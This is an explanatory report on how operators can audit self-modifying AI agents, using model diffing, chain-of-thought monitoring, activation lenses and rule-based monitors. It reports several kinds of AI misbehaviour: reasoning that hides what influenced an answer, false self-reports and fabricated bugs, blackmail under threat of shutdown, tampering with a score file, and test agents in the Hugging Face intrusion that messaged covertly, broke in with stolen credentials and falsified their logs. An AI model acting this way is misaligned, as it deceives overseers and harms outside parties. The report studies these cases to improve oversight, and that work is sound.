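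A crosscoder produces a more detailed comparison. It is a small network that learns to describe the activations of both models with one set of features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the calculation as

*f = ReLU(E[a(old); a(new)] + b)*,

where the square brackets join the two lists of activations, *E* and *b* contain numbers that the crosscoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The crosscoder must then reconstruct both lists from *f* while keeping most features at zero. In that study each model had 960 activations per token, so the crosscoder took in 1,920 numbers and could use 30,720 features. If a feature contributes strongly to reconstructing the new model's activations and hardly at all to the old model's, training may have created it.

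That inference can be wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which researchers knew which features the two models shared. Shared and exclusive features differed in how often they were active when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 real factors, but not when it had 4,096 features for 450 factors. An apparent difference between models can therefore come partly from the design of the crosscoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists attributing a feature to the training itself as an unsolved problem.

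Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models, which would help an operator whose agent switches models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow training, says this approach isolates large and stable differences in behaviour. Cross-architecture comparison requires access to both models' activations, so the creator of an Automaton that rents Claude or GPT models couldn't use it.

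Goel and colleagues tried to make changed models describe their own changes. They made 4,760 small adapters, each of which gave a model a hidden favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. They then used 4,660 of these to train another adapter that makes a changed model name its topic. On the remaining 100, the answers it produced scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for asking the changed model without it and 1.38 for inferring the topic from the changed model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. The method also worked with a kind of secret trigger that wasn't in the training data. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had absorbed, and vice versa. An operator would therefore need thousands of labelled examples for each type of change, including types it hadn't anticipated.

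Newer methods try to avoid such special training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a network trained to describe single activations in words can also describe the difference between two models. It calls the approach promising, but a description of a difference is trustworthy only if the network's descriptions combine consistently. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the old and new models give to every possible next token, on text unrelated to the training, and doesn't use internal activations. These scores can shift even when the model still chooses the same word, so the comparison can reveal changes that don't show in ordinary answers. When a model had been trained on two topics, the method separated them.

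An operator may not need to look inside the model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on internal features with an improved method in which a language model describes the differences in plain language. The two performed about equally well, and the language model usually found more general differences in behaviour. A description such as "accepts short payments from regular customers" would be more useful to the wholesaler than a list of features.

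### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Comparing two models is harder if the new one has learned to conceal what changed. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its trainers hadn't intended, and to hide this objective. Four teams then audited the model without knowing the objective, and three of them discovered it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). In a separate 2025 exercise, Taylor and colleagues found that auditors without access to a model's internals couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

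Such exercises are hard to repeat, because the auditors can't take part again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark for AI auditors. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained each behaviour into models in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to discourage the models from confessing. Combining these options gave 56 models. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one other tool before making ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

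The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many text openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Another tool had the audited model write the user's next message. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, because the model kept writing messages from users who said they worked there.

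Tools that read or altered activations worked less well than the best conversational ones. They helped somewhat with the easiest models, but on those with the stronger training against confession, the auditor did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with them than with chat alone. Some tools distracted the auditor with false leads. In other cases, the auditor had relevant evidence but didn't understand it. For example, one tool pointed to features about competitive programming in a model that faked its solutions, but the auditor kept asking general coding questions.

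Even with a 58.0% success rate, the finance manager would still have a lot of work, because up to nine of the ten guesses in a successful audit could be wrong. Real changes may also be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained each behaviour into a model, and caution that such models may be easier to audit than ones in which a troubling behaviour emerges more diffusely.

The auditor in this benchmark examined each finished model without comparing it with its parent. If the wholesaler kept every checkpoint, it could run last month's payments through both Friday's model and Monday's model, just as it can with two versions of the script. The finance manager could then check the invoices on which the models disagree and spot a new tolerance without interpreting any weights.

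## Finding out why an agent made a decision

The finance manager can run last month's payments through two checkpoints and find that the newer model accepts short payments, but this doesn't show why the agent changed. The edited script doesn't show why either, because its 2 percent tolerance could have come from the transfer fees the agent cited or from an instruction that rewarded a short queue.

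A cause, in the sense that matters to the manager, is something without which the decision would have been less likely. Because a model's replies are partly random, the effect of a factor is a difference between two probabilities:

*effect = P(decision, with the factor) − P(decision, without it)*.

The manager could estimate how much the instruction about the queue affected the decision by running the agent many times on the same payments, with and without the instruction. When the agent names a reason, it claims that the reason changed what it did, and this can be wrong even if every fact it cites is right. For example, the agent may say it loosened the rule because foreign banks deducted fees. The banks may really have deducted them, but the agent might have loosened the rule anyway.

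The manager can use reruns to test only the factors they think of removing. To find other factors to test, they can read the chain of thought the model wrote before it acted, read the agent's explanation afterwards, and examine the model's activations.

### Why long tasks put reasoning into text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that some reasoning has to appear in the text because of the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use results only from the layers below it. A result from a high layer can reach a low one only through the text. Once the model has written a token, that token enters at the bottom of the stack, and the model can work on it through every layer again.

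Suppose a model has 80 layers and a calculation takes 200 steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Even if every layer completed one step, the model would have to write down an intermediate result at least twice. People can usually read what it writes, because it learned to write from human text.

Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this "propensity" and consider it less reliable than necessity. The written reasoning has still been useful. Models that exploited a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and one that followed a planted instruction wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

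The invoice agent probably had to write out some of its reasoning but not all of it. To choose a tolerance, it had to go through a month of unmatched payments and work out how short they usually were, and much of that arithmetic should be in the text. The motive takes hardly any computing, so a model could write out every shortfall without mentioning the queue. Korbak and colleagues concede that even on a hard task, the text may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

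### Hint experiments

A chain of thought is faithful if it states what influenced the answer. Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they assume that the hint caused the switch and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hints also tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged them, so a manager can't assume that a detailed explanation is honest.

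Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7% of these its reasoning acknowledged the hint, according to a judge model. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with the model's size. It also depended on the kind of hint. (The sixth kind only reordered the answers, so Young left it out of this comparison.)

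| What the hint told the model | Share of switches acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The lowest rate is the most worrying for a self-modifying agent, because it constantly reads its own earlier conclusions. If the invoice agent's notes include "this customer always rounds down; accept", the agent could decide a case based on that note without mentioning it in its reasoning.

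These percentages vary widely between studies. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported 39% and Young reported 74.8%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59% with a similar test, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in long reasoning. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may have made them easier to mention, and a different way of judging the same answers raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some switches may also have happened by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the reasoning to mention. Comparisons within a study are therefore more informative than any single rate.

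Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answers separately. Mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. An operator who stores only the agent's final messages would lose most of these mentions.

In another kind of test, researchers alter the reasoning instead of the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The manager could change "the bank deducted €15" to "the bank deducted nothing" in the agent's reasoning and let the agent continue from there. If it still proposed 2 percent, the sentence about fees probably had little effect on the proposal.

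Multiple-choice questions rarely force a model to reason in writing, so the hint experiments mostly measure how readily a model discloses a hint's influence. They leave open how much a model could hide during a task that needs pages of written reasoning. Many researchers now ask the more practical question of whether someone reading the chain of thought could catch misbehaviour, a property they call monitorability. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being a complete account of the decision. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade two parts of monitorability, legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

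### How training can empty the text

Training usually rewards reasoning models based on the final result, not the reasoning that led to it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reasoning text may therefore contain things that training penalises in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

That changes if the trainer starts to penalise bad intentions in the agent's written reasoning. Suppose the wholesaler's weekend training gives the agent 1 point for clearing the clerk's queue and takes away half a point if the reasoning mentions the queue as a motive. Leaving the rule alone earns 0, loosening it and saying why earns 0.5, and loosening it while writing only about transfer fees earns 1. Training reinforces whatever earns the most points, so the agent learns to leave out the motive. A larger penalty doesn't help, because loosening the rule without mentioning the motive still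 earns 1. Rewarding pleasant reasoning has the same effect, because the agent can write it without changing its behaviour.

The pressure can also be indirect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. Chua and Evans found some evidence that training with reward models, which score how good a response looks, makes models less likely to admit what influenced them. Korbak and colleagues also point to length penalties, since a model that must be brief may skip the revealing steps. Models trained on results alone can also leave out what influenced them. Chen and colleagues found that when such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Enough of this training might also make the reasoning drift away from readable English.

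Korbak and colleagues don't want to forbid all training on the reasoning, because some of it might make models reason more safely. But an operator should know when such training is happening, and a self-modifying agent can start it without anyone deciding to. If the invoice agent chose its own training examples, as SEAL does, and kept only the tidy ones, it would teach its successor to write tidy reasoning. The same would be true of an agent that edited its instructions to say that explanations should reassure the manager.

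Conditions for monitoring a model's chain of thought are less favourable in 2026 than when Korbak and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds that its concern rests largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. It still concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

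New designs could also weaken the argument from necessity. Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers more than once before producing a word. If a model with 80 layers could go through them three times, it would have room for 240 steps and could do the 200-step calculation without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people couldn't read any of a model's reasoning.

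### What agents report about their own work

A self-report is the agent's account of its conduct, given when someone asks or when it reports that a task is done. It comes after the action, whereas the chain of thought comes before and can help produce the action. The agent usually bases a self-report on whatever is left in its working context. If a summary has replaced the original reasoning, the agent may just give a likely reason, as a stranger reading the log would.

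Operators can check some of an agent's self-reports against the state of the system. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes several reports that did not match it. The agents in the study had their own machines, email accounts and shell access, and were allowed to edit their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make the agents go wrong.

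One researcher told an agent called Ash a made-up password and then pressed Ash to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it reset its entire local email setup and then claimed that the secret was gone. Ash's owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. The reset had affected only Ash's machine, and its main result was that Ash could no longer use its email.

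In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch whether it became stale. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete", which was true but incomplete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop, but it did not stop the two it had already started.

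An agent can also be wrong about itself. An agent called Flux read its own messages in a chat channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began publishing its source code to compare notes with that copy. Ash, which was reading the same channel, correctly explained the mistake.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often. Their setup also didn't follow the security advice for the software they used, so a careful operator might see fewer failures. Still, the cases suggest how to question an agent. If the manager asks the invoice agent whether the new tolerance is justified, it can just say yes. The manager can instead ask for a list of the affected payments and the fee on each, and check it against the bank statements. Asking twice can also help. When a researcher asked an agent called Jarvis for all emails from a 12-hour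 period, it listed six, then 18 after the researcher told it to cross-check.

Records of an agent's actions don't show its motives, so developers have tried to train models to be more forthcoming. In December 2025, OpenAI published work on training models to make "confessions". Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took a different approach with Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They interrupted the model's past tasks at random points, added a question such as what the most honest course would be, and trained the model on thoughtful answers.

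They then gave the model 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead, and asked for a progress summary. A grading model scored each summary from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training, although nobody asked the model to reflect during the test. This is a large improvement in candour, but the planted bug was in the transcript for the model to read, so the test doesn't show that the model could report a motive that nobody had written down.

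### Reading words inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues mainly describe a method for finding such unwritten content, the Jacobian lens. Unlike model diffing, it describes a single moment in one model's processing. It produces a short list of words that the model is disposed to output, whether or not it ever does.

To build the lens, they measured how a small change to an activation affects the model's final layer, from which the model picks its next word. For each layer *ℓ* they calculated

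*J(ℓ)* = average of *∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)*,

where *h(ℓ, t)* is the activation at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and *t′* is the same token or any later one. The average covers a thousand ordinary texts. In any one text, an activation might push the model towards a word for reasons peculiar to that text, and averaging leaves the general tendency. To read a particular activation, they multiply it by *J(ℓ)* and convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, using the same final step that the model uses when it writes.

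In one example, the model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and answers 8. In its middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A word in the readout might be a by-product that the model never uses, so the researchers tested whether it had any effect. They measured how strongly the activation pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", swapped the two values, changed nothing else and let the model continue. It answered 6, the number of legs on an ant. On 50 prompts that each involved an unspoken middle step, the swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

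They also tested whether the readable part of an activation affects the answer more than the rest. For 90 prompts, they built a representation of the middle step without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens can read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, changed it in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the swap from indirectly altering the readable part.

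The same technique can test what caused a decision. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that faces shutdown and could blackmail an executive to avoid it. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues removed these and similar words from the activations, and the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Suspecting a test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, but there were others, since the model still refused in the great majority of runs, typically saying that blackmail is wrong.

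Another of their cases resembles the harness tampering that operators of self-modifying agents worry about. When asked to improve a system's performance score, Claude Opus 4.6 edited the file containing the score. While it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation".

### What the lens can't read

The readable part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations and typically includes about 25 words at a time. Much of the rest seems to handle routine work such as grammar, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the reasoning is hidden. But some of the rest does affect behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

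The model evidently had another route to the language for tasks it could do automatically. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass the readable part, and they cannot predict which tasks will do so. For example, an invoice agent that had accepted short payments through months of retraining might no longer have anything about tolerances in the readable part when it closed an invoice.

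The readouts also need interpretation. The lens handles one token at a time, so "prompt injection" comes out as two words, and some ideas have no single word. It also doesn't show how the words relate, so a manager who saw "fee", "queue" and "avoid" couldn't tell whether the agent meant to avoid the fee or the queue. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and others may seem to make sense because the reader already has an explanation in mind.

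Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. As with crosscoders, an operator that rents its model can't use the method. An operator whose agent retrains every weekend should rebuild the lens after each retraining, because *J(ℓ)* depends on the weights.

### Three accounts of the 2 percent tolerance

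Suppose the wholesaler runs its own model and has kept the checkpoint and the full context from October 4. The manager reads the chain of thought, asks the agent the next morning for its reason, and has an engineer apply the lens at the point where the agent wrote 0.98. The engineer then runs the agent 20 times with the original context, 20 times without the instruction about the queue, and 20 times without the foreign payments. The table gives three invented outcomes.

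| Evidence | Everything agrees | The lens disagrees | The explanation disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Banks deducted fees | Banks deducted fees | A looser rule would shorten the queue |
| Explanation the next morning | Banks deducted fees | Banks deducted fees | Banks deducted fees |
| Words from the lens | fee, bank, foreign | queue, shorter, excuse | queue, shorter, clerk |
| Runs that loosen the rule, original context | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
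| Without the queue instruction | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Without the foreign payments | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

When all the evidence agrees, the reruns provide most of the support. Removing the foreign payments lowers the chance of a looser rule from 90 to 10 percent, while removing the queue instruction lowers it by only 5 percentage points. The match between the chain of thought and the later explanation adds little, because the agent could read its chain of thought when it wrote the explanation.

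If only the lens output conflicts with the other accounts, the manager shouldn't conclude from three words that the agent lied. The word "queue" might appear just because the instructions mention a queue. But the conflict is a reason to do the reruns, which estimate the effect of the queue instruction at 75 percentage points and that of the foreign payments at 10. Without the lens, the manager might have read two matching accounts and investigated no further.

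The manager needs only the original reasoning, not the lens, to catch the agent that wrote about the queue at night and about fees in the morning. A log of final messages wouldn't contain that reasoning.

If the bank statements show genuine fees in all three cases, the manager might approve a tolerance for foreign payments even after learning that the agent proposed it to shorten the queue. The manager would still have to remove the instruction that rewards a short queue, because the next change it prompts may have no such justification.

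## Reviewing the records: volume, delay and missing data

To find out why the invoice agent loosened one rule, the finance manager compared three accounts of the decision and had an engineer run the agent 60 times. That much work is manageable for a single edit, but an agent that works every night produces thousands of records, and nobody will study most of them so closely. An operator can therefore have access to every record without knowing what the records contain.

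Hugging Face's forensic timeline of the July 2026 intrusion covers about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613. A person reading one action a minute would need about 12 days without a break, or 37 eight-hour working days, to read them all. The intrusion lasted about four and a half days. On July 11, the busiest day, the attacker took 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute, so a person reading at one a minute could not have kept up.

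Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. At one cluster a minute, the reading time drops to 105 hours, but the reader has to trust the grouping. The total number of actions includes only those that Hugging Face could recover.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified vulnerability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing this kind of dangerous work. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents given these tasks tended to look for ways to cheat.

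On July 8, some agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant to supply them with software packages. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later studied the messages and the agents' transcripts. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

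Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described what the attacker had done, but the company didn't know which language model was behind it. OpenAI had records of its agents but hadn't realised that they had attacked anyone. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on July 20 by comparing evidence. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection in a statement the next day.

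Even then, the two companies' explanation of the attack may have been wrong. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI said much the same. METR studied the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face could hardly have settled this from its log of actions, since an agent might break into the same server and copy the same files for either purpose.

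### Four chances to notice

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble long before July 20. The table lists the occasions that its technical report describes.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning, which they traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board | Advised that the run didn't need to stop |
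| July 5 | An alert after the package server failed, then an unauthorised user account and other signs of a break-in | Took the server offline, replaced it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Stopped the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The June 27 alert is the most instructive for an operator, because the monitoring worked. A tool raised the alarm within a day of the agents gaining administrator access to the server. The people who investigated found the message board but judged that the run could continue. OpenAI says that even after the July 5 alert, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or appreciate how much the agents' communication mattered. More logging wouldn't have helped much, because the finding hadn't reached anyone who would treat it as serious.

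Detection time depends on the starting point, so a single figure can mislead. OpenAI identified the link between its agents and Hugging Face 23 days after the June alert, nine days after the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and one day after the July 19 alert. An operator that wants to improve should record separately when something happened, when a person or tool first noticed it, and when someone with the authority to stop it understood what it was.

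OpenAI also discovered its involvement partly by luck. The July 19 alert concerned later activity that took place inside OpenAI's own systems and had no role in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, there would have been no such alert, and OpenAI might have learned of its involvement only when Hugging Face traced the server name.

Hugging Face reacted faster, cutting the agents off on July 13, two days after they first ran commands there. Its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security signals from routine noise. The agents still spent a weekend moving through the company's systems, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach an employee within minutes on any day of the week.

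### What six days of outside review involved

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board. The copy contained 1.2 million entries because the agents had split their files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, with some entries left unclassified.

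The team couldn't have read this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million English words and would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people dividing the transcripts among them over six working days would have less than seven minutes for each one.

They therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used an estimated $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised their usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few operators could afford a review on this scale for every incident, and an outside reviewer would have struggled to carry one out without the developer's help.

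The team also couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask OpenAI for each set of data. OpenAI picked the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion, so it would have missed any agent that used the message board without leaving those signs. After the researchers pointed out this kind of limitation, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, from a broader search for any agent that had interacted with the board. The researchers couldn't question the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

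OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

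Under the agreed scope, METR didn't assess some of what an operator would most want to know about: OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the alerts, and the message boards that agents had used during training since May.

### Gaps in the transcripts

More than half of METR's transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because when an agent's container (its isolated working environment) reset, the most recent part of the transcript disappeared, along with the agent's memory of it. Messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board.

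Because the board survived the resets, METR could use it to estimate how much was missing. METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. The wholesaler does a similar check each morning when it compares closed invoices with the agent's event records. Neither check can reveal activity missing from both records, and some agents had also exchanged files through outside services that the copy of the board didn't cover.

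The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed the action times and checked its method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI could retrieve. Small timing errors make little difference to a count of messages per hour, but they matter much more for determining whether an agent read another agent's suggestion before acting or had the same idea independently.

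About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool use. The falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests, but METR warns that more careful ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI's technical report, however, says that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR hadn't seen that report before publication and didn't try to reconcile the two accounts. Both could be accurate if OpenAI's monitors use a different log from the transcripts it gave METR, but neither report establishes this.

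There is similar doubt about the copy of the message board, which OpenAI made on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that hosted the board. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and it considers serious alteration unlikely. If a witness had held a hash of the board from July 18, reviewers could have checked whether any message posted by then had been changed or deleted.

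### When a model does the reading

Hugging Face had its own agents analyse the full log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days, but it did not publish the agents' error rate.

One of METR's analysis agents left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without drawing attention to the most important findings, so the researchers had to review this analysis as well as the transcripts. They could check only some of the agents' work, and they think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

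The results also depended on how the researchers worded the question. When a model searched the transcripts for agents that were interested in tampering with their own records, it found them in at least 20% of the transcripts. Earlier searches used looser criteria that also counted some other forms of cheating, and they produced estimates of around 50%. An operator who receives such a percentage from a model should ask to see the instructions the model was given and some borderline cases.

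Most worryingly, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under an innocent description. The analysis agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to recheck, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board.

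This could easily happen to the wholesaler. Suppose the invoice agent describes its new tolerance as "handle foreign bank fees", and a model summarises the week's changes for the finance manager. If the model relies on the agent's description, the manager will read about bank fees but won't learn that the rule also accepts overpayments of any size. The manager could have the model summarise the diff before it sees the agent's description, then list any differences between its summary and that description. Each statement in the summary should also point to a record, so the manager can check a few records, including some the model considered unimportant.

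Another reason for caution in METR's case is that GPT-5.6 Sol had run about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the researchers were using a model to investigate copies of itself. They found no specific case of the model lying about what it read, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have been more independent, though the same innocent description could still have misled it.

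### Rules, a model and a person

METR and Hugging Face were reconstructing events that had already happened. To stop a harmful action, an operator has to review it before the harness carries it out, which leaves even less time to read. Operators usually review in layers. Simple rules screen every action and flag the few that look risky, a model checks those in context, and a person handles any that the model classifies as harmful.

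Zhang and colleagues built and tested the two automatic layers in their October 2026 paper on auditing agent traces. Some of their rules apply to a single pending action, such as a shell command that contains certain words. Others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. For the invoice agent, a single-action rule might select any edit to the matching script, and a sequence rule might select a change to a customer's tolerance that follows an email from that customer.

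When a rule selects an action, the harness pauses the action while the model auditor reads the agent's task and most recent records. The auditor labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the agent. The software then blocks the action, terminates the agent and saves the auditor's explanation as an incident report.

Zhang and colleagues had the model that served as auditor also write the rules and its own instructions. It began with a rule that selected any action capable of changing something or sending information out. In each of five rounds it studied the cases that the system had got wrong and proposed a revision, which the software accepted only if it improved the score

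*J = r − f − 0.1 × C/C₀*,

where *r* is the share of harmful runs that the system flagged, *f* is the share of harmless runs that it flagged, *C* is the average cost of auditing a run, and *C₀* is that cost at the start. On the training runs, the score rose from 0.325 to 0.829. The factor of 0.1 expresses how much the operator cares about cost. With this value, a revision that halved the original cost would be worthwhile even if it lowered the detection rate by up to five percentage points. A bank might want a smaller factor than a company whose agent sorts holiday photographs.

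The researchers then tested the system on 149 recorded runs from a benchmark of workplace tasks, 81 of which were harmful.

| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules and instructions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

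The revised system used 69% fewer tokens than a full audit and raised half as many false alarms, but it missed more harmful runs. The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the revised system missed. In five of these, the rules never selected the decisive action. One such action was a software package upgrade, and another was a Python call that was not on the keyword list. In the other five, the auditor examined the decisive action but judged it too leniently.

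The false-alarm rate is less certain than it appears in the table. On a separate validation set of 74 runs, the revised system flagged 24.2% of the harmless ones. The researchers had also left out every run on which the benchmark's two methods of judging harm disagreed, so the system wasn't tested on the cases that people would find hardest to classify. In two multi-agent simulations, it flagged all 20 attacks and none of the 20 harmless runs, but those harmless runs didn't include legitimate uses of sensitive operations, which are a common source of false alarms.

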